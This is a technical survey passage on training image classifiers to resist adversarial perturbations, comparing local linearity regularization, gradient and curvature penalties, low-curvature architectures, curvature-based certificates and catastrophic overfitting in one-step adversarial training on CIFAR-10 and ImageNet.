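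The CIFAR-10 networks used λ = 4 and μ = 3, with a weight of 2 on the ordinary loss. The example loss then contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the objective, the linearity term 4 × 8 = 32 and the gradient term 3 × 8 = 24. Penalties this large would outweigh the ordinary loss early in training, and Qin and colleagues increased the budget gradually from 0 to 8 over the first 15 of 110 epochs. Because batch normalization rescales a layer's outputs using averages over the current batch, they also computed these averages on the unaltered images and reused them at the shifted points, so that γ compares two values of the same function.

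The bound has to hold for every δ, so the natural quantity to penalize is the overall size of the gradient, but LLR's gradient term penalizes only the component along δ_LLR. A third NeurIPS reviewer did not see the logic of this, and the paper gives no separate argument for it. This choice may matter little as the loss becomes closer to linear. If the loss is exactly linear, no point departs from linearity more than any other, so δ_LLR is the random starting point. The average of (gᵀδ)² over random starting points is ε²/3 times the squared length of the gradient, so over many training steps the term would penalize the gradient in all directions.

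### Why softplus replaces ReLU

Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, the function ln(1 + eᶻ), because their regularizer requires a smooth loss. The gradient at an image carries no information about a ReLU kink a short distance away. The kinks also affect the weight update, which differentiates the input gradient g with respect to the weights and so involves the activation function's second derivative. For ReLU, this is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Softplus has a continuous slope and a non-zero second derivative everywhere.

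Smooth activations also help ordinary adversarial training. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet at ε = 4 with a one-step attack and tested them with 200 PGD steps. With ReLU, robust accuracy was 33.0%. It rose to 36.9% when they kept ReLU in the network but used the slope of a sharpened softplus to compute gradients. With the sharpened softplus in the network as well, it reached 38.7%, at almost the same clean accuracy. LLR should therefore be compared with baselines that use the same activation function, and Qin and colleagues trained such baselines for CIFAR-10.

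### Whether the linearity term is enough by itself

The table of example losses suggests that γ alone can't make a network safe, because γ = 0 for the steep line. Qin and colleagues argue that with cross-entropy it nearly can, since a small γ forces the gradient term to be small too. They use a quadratic model of the loss:

$$\ell(x+\delta)=\ell(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}G\,\delta+e(\delta)$$

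G is the curvature that the loss would have if the class scores were exactly linear in the pixels. It is the same matrix that Singla and colleagues derived for ReLU networks, W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ. The term e(δ) is whatever the model gets wrong. Moving the linear terms to the other side gives

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}G\,\delta\;\le\;\gamma+|e(\delta)|$$

What remains is to relate G to the gradient. Suppose the scores do change linearly, and weight each class by its probability. Then δᵀGδ is the variance of the score changes, and gᵀδ is their average minus the change in the correct class's score. A variance is a weighted sum of squared deviations from the average, so it is at least as large as the correct class's own contribution, which is p_y(gᵀδ)², where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Therefore

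$$|g^{\top}\delta|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\big(\gamma+|e(\delta)|\big)}$$

If the scores are roughly linear, cross-entropy curves upwards wherever it is steep, unless the network is already very wrong.

The argument requires that the network give the correct class a reasonable probability and that e(δ) be small. For example, with p_y = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and e = 0, the gradient term is at most 0.47. The loss starts at 0.11 and can't exceed 0.11 + 0.47 + 0.10 = 0.68, just under the threshold of 0.69, so no permitted change can make the network misclassify the image. With p_y = 0.6, the limit is 1.19, so the image may be vulnerable.

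The steep line 0.5 + t illustrates the condition on e(δ). Its γ is 0 and its gradient term is 8, and it satisfies the inequality only because e(δ) is so large. In the quadratic model with two classes, a loss of 0.5 with a slope of 1 implies a curvature of about 1.5, so at t = 8 the model predicts a loss about 49 higher than the line. This difference is e(δ). A network could produce such a line only if the curvature of its scores exactly cancelled the curvature of cross-entropy. The paper assumes that e(δ) is negligible but does not measure it.

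The earlier argument, based on cross-entropy never being negative, does not need this condition, although Qin and colleagues do not use that argument. For a loss that is not quite linear, it limits the gradient term to ℓ(x) + γ and the worst loss within the budget to 2ℓ(x) + 2γ, however large the quadratic model's error is. For the image with p_y = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the worst loss is then at most 0.41, which is lower than their limit. The steep line would need a γ of at least 7.5 when both sides of the image are considered. But this argument's limit on the gradient term never falls below ℓ(x), whereas their bound shrinks to zero as γ and e(δ) do.

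An ablation, in which they trained networks without the gradient term, partly supports the argument:

| Data and network | Penalties | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-8, ε = 8 | γ only | 84.8% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-8, ε = 8 | γ and gradient term | 86.8% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152, ε = 4 | γ only | 71.4% | 41.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152, ε = 4 | γ and gradient term | 72.7% | 47.0% |

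On CIFAR-10, γ alone gave most of the robustness, but on ImageNet, removing the gradient term lowered robustness by 5.7 points. The gradient term may matter more on ImageNet because networks are usually less certain of the right answer when there are 1,000 classes, which makes p_y smaller and the bound looser. Training on ImageNet also used only two search steps per batch, which may have missed much of the true γ.

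### Results on CIFAR-10

The Multi-Targeted attack takes each wrong class in turn and tries to raise its score above that of the correct class. It succeeds if any wrong class ends up with a higher score than the correct one. Qin and colleagues ran it for 200 steps from 20 random starting points on all 10,000 test images. They also used an Untargeted attack, which at each step tries to raise the score of whichever wrong class scores highest, and a weaker 20-step attack that changes pixel values according to the sign of the gradient.

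Besides adversarial training and CURE, they compared LLR with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against how much an attack changes the network's output. These are the results for WideResNet-40-8 with softplus at ε = 8:

| Method | Clean | 20-step sign attack | Untargeted | Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
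| CURE | 84.5% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| LLR | 86.3% | 56.4% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

LLR was the most robust under the strongest attack, at 52.81%, compared with 50.53% for TRADES and 49.79% for adversarial training. Croce and Hein (2020) later used AutoAttack and found almost the same figure for LLR, 52.84%, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*.

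Adversarial training was ahead under the two weaker attacks, but it lost 5.5 points between the Untargeted and the Multi-Targeted attack, while LLR lost 2.1. Qin and colleagues suggest that standard adversarial training may leave some gradient masking, and that LLR avoids it by making the loss linear. But TRADES lost only 1.1 points and CURE 2.2, so a small drop is weak evidence for the value of the linearity penalty.

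LLR's lead over TRADES is also less secure than it looks in the table. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that well-trained TRADES networks usually have a clean accuracy of 84–85%, not 87–88%, and suspected that these baselines were not tuned for robustness. The reviewer remained sceptical after the authors' reply. TRADES's developers had published a WideResNet-34-10 that supports the suspicion. It had 84.9% clean accuracy and 52.6% robust accuracy under the same Multi-Targeted attack. That robust accuracy is within a quarter of a point of LLR's, although the architectures differ. On CIFAR-10, then, LLR roughly matched the best existing method, which is also the claim in the abstract.

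The advantage over standard adversarial training is clearer, at 3 points with the same network and activation function. Adversarial training reached only 46.9% with ReLU, so ignoring the difference in activation function would have doubled the gap.

LLR also did much better than CURE. On the smaller WideResNet-28-8 with softplus, accuracy under the Multi-Targeted attack was 45.4% for CURE, 49.4% for LLR without the gradient term and 51.1% for full LLR. Most of the improvement came without the gradient term, which suggests that it helps to search for the worst departure from linearity instead of checking one fixed point. But CURE and LLR also measure different things at the chosen point, so the search may not explain all of that improvement.

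### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet experiments used ResNet-152 and, to limit computation, only the first 1,000 test images. For the same reason, Qin and colleagues left out the Multi-Targeted attack, which would have had to try every wrong class and could have taken days on 50 graphics processors. The robust accuracies are for the Untargeted attack. The third method in the table, feature denoising, combines adversarial training with extra layers that smooth the network's internal signals.

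| Budget | Method | Inner steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 4 | Adversarial training | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| ε = 4 | Feature denoising | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| ε = 4 | LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| ε = 16 | Adversarial training | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| ε = 16 | Feature denoising | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| ε = 16 | LLR | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

At ε = 4, LLR was 7.3 points more robust than adversarial training and 3.5 points more accurate on clean images. It used two inner steps instead of 30 and took about a fifth of the training time. Each robust accuracy was measured on 1,000 images and has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap in robustness. This is the best single result in favor of replacing adversarial training with a linearity penalty. The comparison omits TRADES because attempts to make it perform competitively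 on ImageNet failed. Without the gradient term, LLR's lead in robustness would shrink to 1.6 points, which is within the sampling error.

Within a year, Xie and colleagues broke the record by adversarially training a larger network, EfficientNet-L1, with smooth activations. It reached 82.2% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy at ε = 4. The comparison with LLR is unequal because the network is larger, but the result shows that adversarial training had not reached its limit on ImageNet.

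At ε = 16, no network kept more than 8% robust accuracy, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower than adversarial training's. Qin and colleagues think this budget is too large for a meaningful test. In one attacked photograph of a bobsled, the perturbation erased the kerbs of the track and added faint images to the white background, changes that a person can easily see.

Linearity is also much harder to achieve over such a distance, because the error of the linear prediction grows roughly with the square of the budget. Keeping γ the same at ε = 16 as at ε = 4 therefore requires about a sixteenth of the curvature. The training schedule may have contributed too. According to the paper, the budget was set to rise from 0 to 16 over 90 epochs, but training ended after 55. If both numbers are right, the network never trained at the full budget.

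### Training with one or two search steps

The promise of LLR is that a short search is enough. To test this, Qin and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-8s on CIFAR-10 with one or two inner steps, using either adversarial training or LLR. They set μ to zero, so that LLR had only the linearity term:

| Training | Inner steps | Clean accuracy | Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
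| Adversarial training | 2 | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| LLR, γ only | 1 | 93.0% | 1.6% |
| LLR, γ only | 2 | 90.5% | 44.5% |

With two steps, LLR gave 44.5% robust accuracy and adversarial training gave 0%. After LLR, the values of γ on test images were also similar to those after 20-step adversarial training, so the penalty had the intended effect on the loss surface. Two-step adversarial training need not give 0%, though. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later reached 48.4% with it, using better settings and a smaller network, under a different attack.

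One step was not enough for LLR either. The network kept a clean accuracy of 93.0%, close to that of ordinary training, but had almost no robustness. Yet its loss surface looks smooth in the paper's plot around one test image, while the surfaces of the networks adversarially trained with one or two steps look jagged. A smooth two-dimensional plot of the loss is therefore poor evidence of robustness, because the loss may still be steep there or may curve in directions that the plot doesn't include.

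Using more than two steps improved robust accuracy further. The γ-only network in the ablation, trained with ten steps under the standard CIFAR-10 settings, had 49.4% robust accuracy, 4.9 points more than with two steps, but its clean accuracy was 5.7 points lower. For the main CIFAR-10 results, Qin and colleagues used 10 steps for WideResNet-28-8 and 15 for WideResNet-40-8. Mądry and colleagues had used seven for adversarial training.

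LLR therefore keeps the min-max structure of adversarial training. Its inner search looks for the largest prediction error instead of the highest loss, but it still has to search for a worst point in every batch. For this reason, Andriushchenko and Flammarion say that LLR takes about as much computation as PGD training. The search takes so much computation that Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced it with a single random point when they compared LLR with their own method. Their figures for "LLR" therefore describe a penalty that takes less computation than the one Qin and colleagues tested.

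## Gradient penalties and networks built to have low curvature

Penalizing the size of the input gradient at the unaltered image avoids LLR's search for a worst point, but the loss may still curve a short distance away. Other researchers therefore added a curvature penalty, or limited the curvature of every layer so that the network can't curve sharply anywhere.

### Penalizing the size of the input gradient

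The penalty follows from the arithmetic behind FGSM. For a loss that is linear within the budget, the inner maximum of adversarial training is the loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is the gradient's ℓ1 norm, ‖g‖₁:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[\ell(x)+g^{\top}\delta\big]=\ell(x)+\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

For a linear loss, minimizing the right-hand side is equivalent to adversarial training but doesn't require running an attack. If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the change to the input, the penalty becomes the Euclidean length of the gradient.

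Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues credit the ℓ1 formula to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues and note that Ross and Doshi-Velez had trained networks with such an objective in 2017. Drucker and Le Cun introduced the technique of training through an input gradient in 1992 to make networks generalize better, as Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) note in *SOAR*.

Unlike CURE's penalty, this one distinguishes the two straight-line losses from the earlier examples. At ε = 8, it is 8 for the steep line 0.5 + t and 0.16 for the shallow line 0.5 + 0.02t. But it ignores curvature, so it is also 0.16 for the loss 0.5 + 0.02t + t²/8, even though a two-class model with that loss gives the wrong answer from about t = 1.2.

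A network can also shrink its gradient by becoming very confident. With two classes, the slope of cross-entropy is proportional to the probability of the wrong class. Suppose the correct class's score is 10 higher than the wrong class's, and each unit of t reduces this lead by 2. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.00005, and the penalty at ε = 8 is only 0.0007. But the lead disappears at t = 5, well below ε.

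Early results were weak. Ma and colleagues trained a small ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ1 penalty. Their best variant, which measured the gradient at a slightly attacked image, had 32.3% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 8, compared with 42.9% for adversarial training.

### Natural input gradients on ImageNet

In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the penalty again with a more modern network. They used Swin-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, they trained it for another 100 epochs on unaltered images with this objective:

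$$0.8\,\ell(x)+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|g\|_1$$

Here ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 is the standard deviation by which they divide pixel values before the network receives them. The weights make the penalty 1.5 times as strong, relative to the loss, as the linear formula implies. For comparison, they adversarially trained the same network with PGD-3, using an established recipe. These are the robust accuracies under AutoAttack:

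| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The gradient penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at ε = 4, and each batch took 1.85 seconds instead of 2.94. Increasing the penalty's weight raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The gap between the two methods almost closed at ε = 1, although Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that adversarial training with a smaller perturbation budget might have widened it again.

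This is much stronger evidence than most earlier gradient penalties had, because AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. Doubling the number of steps in its gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. Training with the penalty also remained stable for all 100 epochs. One-step adversarial training can collapse, and on the same network, FGSM training with random starting points did so after about 43 epochs.

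Why did it work this time? Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute most of the difference to smooth activation functions. They took a ResNet-50 with ReLU and made copies with GeLU and SiLU, two smooth functions of roughly the same shape. After three epochs of fine-tuning to let the networks adjust, they trained each one for 50 epochs by both methods:

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ε = 4 |
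|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| Adversarial | GeLU | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU added 23 points of robust accuracy under the gradient penalty but only one point under adversarial training. ReLU's kinks interfere with the weight update, which is also why Qin and colleagues used softplus in LLR. The ReLU network's clean accuracy also collapsed, which suggests that the penalty was too strong for it. A weaker penalty might have hurt accuracy less, so the 23-point gain may be specific to this setting. Even with smooth activations, training failed without an adaptive optimizer such as Adam and a very low initial learning rate.

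On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, a variant of ResNet-18 trained with the penalty reached 77.7% clean accuracy and 39.6% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training reached 69.8% and 42.1%. This baseline's clean accuracy is poor, since Mądry and colleagues' narrow network had already reached 79.4% with adversarial training. The difference in clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence of an advantage for the penalty.

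The gradient penalty also lowered curvature on ImageNet. At unaltered images, the penalized and the adversarially trained Swin-B had the same average gradient length, 0.31, and almost the same curvature. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian averaged 0.79 in one and 0.75 in the other, compared with roughly a million in the ordinary network. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved the images towards their attacked versions, gradient and curvature rose faster in the penalized network. This probably explains much of the 4.5-point gap, because a penalty at the image only indirectly controls the loss away from it.

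The direction of the gradient seems to matter as well as its size. In a separate experiment, Swin-B was trained so that the gradients of its class scores were strongest along the edges of objects in the image, with no penalty on their size. The network kept 35.0% robust accuracy at ε = 4. A later paper, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), tries to avoid computing input gradients. Its regularized network kept a test accuracy of 99.53%, on par with the original, though standard settings had lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

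### SOAR and the second-order approximation

Ma and colleagues kept the gradient and added the curvature. Their method, SOAR (second-order adversarial regularizer), starts from the Taylor expansion and puts both into one matrix:

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+\tfrac12\,\tilde\delta^{\top}M\,\tilde\delta-\tfrac12,\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}H&g\\ g^{\top}&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \tilde\delta=\begin{pmatrix}\delta\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

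Multiplying this out gives back the familiar terms gᵀδ and ½δᵀHδ. If the image has d pixel values, the squared length of the extended vector is at most dε² + 1. The worst loss within the budget therefore depends on that number and on the size of M. SOAR estimates the size of M by multiplying it by a random vector z, which gives the penalty

$$R=\frac{d\varepsilon^2+1}{2}\,\|Mz\|_2$$

As in CURE, the product with H comes from two gradients a short distance apart.

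The penalty covers much larger changes than the attacker can make. It replaces the attacker's budget with a ball that encloses it, and for CIFAR-10 that ball includes changes of 55ε to a single pixel value.

More seriously, a second-order approximation fails where the network is very confident. In the example with a lead of 10, the curvature at the image is only about 0.0002, and the approximation gives a loss of about 0.007 at t = 8, where the actual loss is 6.0. Ma and colleagues saw this in training. When they computed the penalty at the image itself, the networks became almost 100% confident and the penalty stopped working.

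To avoid this, SOAR first moves each image by a one-step attack with half the budget, then computes both the loss and the penalty at the new point. SOAR is therefore partly one-step adversarial training. It was also hard to train, and needed a pretrained network, clipped gradients and early stopping.

On ResNet-10 at ε = 8, the results first looked excellent. The table compares SOAR with adversarial training and with the ℓ1 penalty, under PGD with 1,000 steps and under three of AutoAttack's four attacks:

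| Attack | Adversarial training | ℓ1 penalty | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 80.6% | 65.8% | 88.0% |
| PGD-1000 | 42.2% | 31.9% | 54.7% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 41.6% | 31.2% | 53.4% |
| Square (no gradients) | 47.8% | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| Targeted APGD on score differences | 39.0% | 27.6% | 18.3% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. SOAR was about 12 points ahead of adversarial training when APGD was used to raise the cross-entropy, but 21 points behind when it was used to reduce the correct class's lead in score.

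The Square result suggests gradient masking. Square only observes the network's outputs, so it should usually do worse than an attack that can also use gradients. It did 6 points worse against the adversarially trained network, but 17 points better than APGD on cross-entropy against SOAR, which suggests that SOAR's cross-entropy gradients were misleading. Ma and colleagues consider masking a possible cause, along with overfitting to cross-entropy attacks and an approximation that is too inaccurate at ε = 8. They add that some of the robustness must be real, because accuracy didn't fall to zero. At ε = 4, SOAR kept 52.6% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 60.1% for adversarial training.

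SOAR had passed an earlier check with SimBA, another gradient-free attack, with a robust accuracy of 68.6%, the highest of the methods compared. A weak gradient-free attack can therefore miss gradient masking that a stronger one finds. The same doubt applies to the check that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran on CURE with SPSA. Ma and colleagues wanted to include CURE and LLR in their comparison but could not reproduce the published results of either.

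### Limiting curvature layer by layer

SOAR and CURE measure curvature only near training images and require computing extra gradients. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) limited curvature everywhere by controlling the network's components.

Multiplying a function by ten multiplies both its gradient and its Hessian by ten, so a network with small gradients tends to have a small Hessian even if it is no closer to linear. Normalized curvature removes this effect of scale by dividing the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue by the length of the gradient.

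A network with one input and two layers, f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), shows how the layers determine it. By the chain rule,

$$f'=f_2'\,f_1',\qquad f''=f_2''\,(f_1')^2+f_2'\,f_1''$$

and dividing the second equation by the first gives

$$\frac{f''}{f'}=\frac{f_1''}{f_1'}+f_1'\,\frac{f_2''}{f_2'}$$

Each layer contributes its own normalized curvature, multiplied by the slope of the layers before it. For real networks, Srinivas and colleagues proved an upper bound of the same form, with each layer's width as an additional factor. A network therefore has low normalized curvature if its activation functions bend gently and its linear layers don't stretch their inputs much. Three components control this:

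- The activation function is a shifted softplus, ln((1 + e^{βx})/2)/β. Its normalized curvature is at most β. As β falls to zero the function becomes the straight line x/2, and as β grows it approaches ReLU.
- Spectral normalization divides the weights of each linear or convolutional layer by the largest factor by which they can stretch an input.
- A modified batch normalization layer can stretch its input by at most a factor γ.

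The network learns β and γ for each layer, and the training objective penalizes their size. The penalty adds up the β values and the logarithms of the γ values, because the product in the actual bound would grow exponentially with depth. Computing the penalty requires no input gradients, because it depends only on the network.

Srinivas and colleagues tested ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The attack was PGD with a budget of 0.2 on the Euclidean length of the change:

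| Training | Gradient length | Normalized curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 38.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 45.0% |

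This experiment separates the effects of curvature and gradient size better than any of the others so far. Reducing normalized curvature to about a quarter of its original value, with slightly larger gradients, added less than 2 points of robust accuracy, while the gradient penalty added 22. Low curvature helped more once the gradients were small, adding another 4.6 points.

CURE more than halved the gradient length, even though its penalty has no term for gradient size. This fits the earlier argument that straightening cross-entropy on both sides of an image also forces its gradient down. Conversely, the gradient penalty also reduced normalized curvature, from 271 to 89. Srinivas and colleagues explain that one part of the loss's Hessian consists of products of score gradients, so that part shrinks when those gradients do.

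The budget in this comparison was small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, moving every pixel value of a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, almost nine times the budget. The adversarial baseline was trained with only three PGD steps and a length of 0.1. In a further test with targeted APGD, at a budget that the paper does not state, low curvature plus the gradient penalty kept 52.5% accuracy and adversarial training 55.2%. Combining all three raised this to 59.2%, with about the same clean accuracy as adversarial training alone. CURE with a gradient penalty reached 60.8% without adversarial training, but lost another point of clean accuracy. It therefore beat adversarial training in this test, although the adversarial baseline had been trained only against small changes.

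### Low-curvature activations in adversarial training

Changing only the activation function is simpler. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) compares activation functions in ResNet-18s trained with PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. The researchers studied robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images during long adversarial training while it keeps rising on training images.

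One series used the function x · sigmoid(βx), where the sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^{−βx}). Its largest second derivative is β/2, so β sets the curvature directly. These are the robust accuracies after 200 epochs:

| β | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 45.2% | 1.8 |
| 1 (SiLU) | 56.2% | 48.9% | 7.3 |
| 2 | 69.7% | 49.6% | 20.1 |
| 4 | 83.0% | 49.9% | 33.1 |
| 10 | 89.2% | 50.6% | 38.6 |

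Lower curvature did reduce the gap, as the title says, but only because accuracy on training images fell. On test images, the networks with the lowest curvature were the least robust. A very small β makes the activation almost linear, and a network of nearly linear layers has trouble fitting the data. At its best epoch, ReLU reached 51.1%, compared with 49.4% for SiLU.

The benefit appeared when training continued past the best epoch. On CIFAR-100, ReLU and SiLU had almost the same robust accuracy at their best epochs (25.9% and 25.8%), but by the end of training ReLU had dropped to 18.8% and SiLU only to 24.3%. Singla and colleagues found the same pattern with leaky ReLU, which has a kink but a smaller change of slope, so smoothness was not the cause. They tested with PGD-20, while *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies the same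 property of activations and evaluates networks with AutoAttack.

### Turning a curvature bound into a guarantee

A certificate gives a radius around an image within which no change can alter the network's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. It is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst permitted changes, whereas accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

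The lower bound behind CURE provides such a radius once its curvature value is a limit, K, that holds everywhere. *Compositional Curvature Bounds* applies it to the lead c of the correct class's score over another class, with g as the gradient of that lead:

$$r=\frac{\sqrt{\|g\|^2+2Kc}-\|g\|}{K}$$

The certified radius is the smallest r over all the other classes. With a lead of 2 and a gradient of length 1, r is 1.24 if K is 1 but only 0.19 if K is 100. A loose estimate of K therefore makes the certificate almost useless, even if the network is nearly linear.

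Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived the first such limits on curvature for deep networks. They look for the point nearest the image where the two classes' scores are equal. This search is hard in general because the scores curve, but the squared distance to the image always curves upwards. Given limits on the scores' curvature, they can weight the score difference and the squared distance so that their sum has no false minima. The solution gives a guaranteed radius. If the solution lies exactly on the decision boundary, it is also the closest adversarial example. This happened for 44% of MNIST's handwritten digits with a two-layer network and 20% with a four-layer network.

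Their limit on curvature multiplies the sizes of the weight matrices, so it grows quickly with depth. They therefore added it to the training loss as a penalty. These are the average radii, measured as Euclidean length, for networks with sigmoid activations on MNIST:

| Layers | Clean accuracy without penalty | Radius | Clean accuracy with penalty | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.4% | 0.485 | 98.1% | 0.847 |
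| 3 | 98.4% | 0.069 | 97.7% | 1.078 |
| 4 | 98.4% | 0.005 | 97.4% | 1.053 |

Most of the improvement for the deeper networks comes from a tighter limit. CROWN, an older certificate that uses slopes instead of curvature, guaranteed an average radius of 0.195 for the four-layer network without the penalty and 0.406 with it, so the network itself probably became more robust as well. Singla and Feizi computed their radii only against the class with the second-highest score. A complete guarantee would require the smallest radius over all nine wrong classes.

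These were small, fully connected networks, which do poorly on CIFAR-10. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* extends the approach to convolutional networks. It calculates the limit one layer at a time, using the same chain rule as above, with the largest possible slope and curvature of each layer in place of the actual ones. If no layer can stretch its input, the limit for the whole network is simply the sum of the layers' curvatures. The certificates for CIFAR-10 again use Euclidean length:

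| Network and training | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 80.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional, curvature penalty | 61.2% | 49.5% | 33.4% | 17.0% |
| Fully connected, ordinary | 61.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully connected, curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |

The guarantee lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy by almost 19 points. The fully connected network lost no clean accuracy, but its accuracy was no higher than 62% to begin with. The certificates can be quite tight. For another fully connected network, with 56.2% clean accuracy, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 47.2% and accuracy under PGD was 48.5%, so accuracy under the worst permitted changes must lie between those two figures.

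The radii are much smaller than the budgets in the attack experiments. A Euclidean radius of 108/255 covers every change of up to about 2/255 per pixel value, but a guarantee at ε = 8 would need a radius of about 443/255.

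## The case for adding a linearity penalty to a one-step attack

Andriushchenko and Flammarion give the penalty a smaller role than CURE or LLR does. They still train on attacked images but use a single FGSM step per attack, so the penalty only has to keep the loss close enough to linear for that step to land near the worst permitted change. Training on the FGSM point also pushes down steep slopes that a linearity penalty doesn't affect, such as that of the line 0.5 + t.

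### How one-step training collapses

To see when FGSM stops working, they measured gradient alignment, which is the average cosine of the angle between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8 for 30 epochs and followed it on test images. Around epoch 23, these numbers changed within a single epoch:

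| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so one step was almost as effective as many. Afterwards, the two attacks perturbed images in unrelated directions. Networks trained this way ended with a clean accuracy of about 85%, so an accuracy of 86.7% under FGSM means the attack had become harmless and the network was, in effect, training on clean images from then on.

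Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that a collapsed network remains vulnerable to short steps. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked such a network with FGSM steps of different lengths. Accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2 but was unexpectedly high at a step of 6.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network every 25 batches and found that robustness collapsed over about 75 batches, which looks instantaneous when measured once per epoch. Over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Teymourian and colleagues had less warning in their run, where gradient alignment began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

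Clean accuracy did not reveal the collapse in Pan's run. It rose from 73% to 80% over the same 100 batches in which accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%. Accuracy under three-step PGD, a weak multi-step attack, was also misleading because it rose to 86%. The first test images to lose their robustness were mostly those on which the correct class initially had the smallest lead. Pan attributes the collapse to a drift of the weights that barely affects the training loss, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute it to the loss of linearity.

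FGSM training starts out well because an untrained network is already fairly linear on this scale. The ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85 before training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that alignment is at least 0.5 in a randomly initialized network with one convolutional layer, if the network has enough filters and the image has enough patches. The network must therefore learn something during training that destroys the linearity.

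### A network with four filters

To find out what that is, they trained a network small enough to inspect. It had one layer of four 3 × 3 filters, followed by ReLU and a layer that computes the class scores. With FGSM training at ε = 10, it collapsed around epoch 6 in the same way as the ResNet, so catastrophic overfitting doesn't require a deep or very large network.

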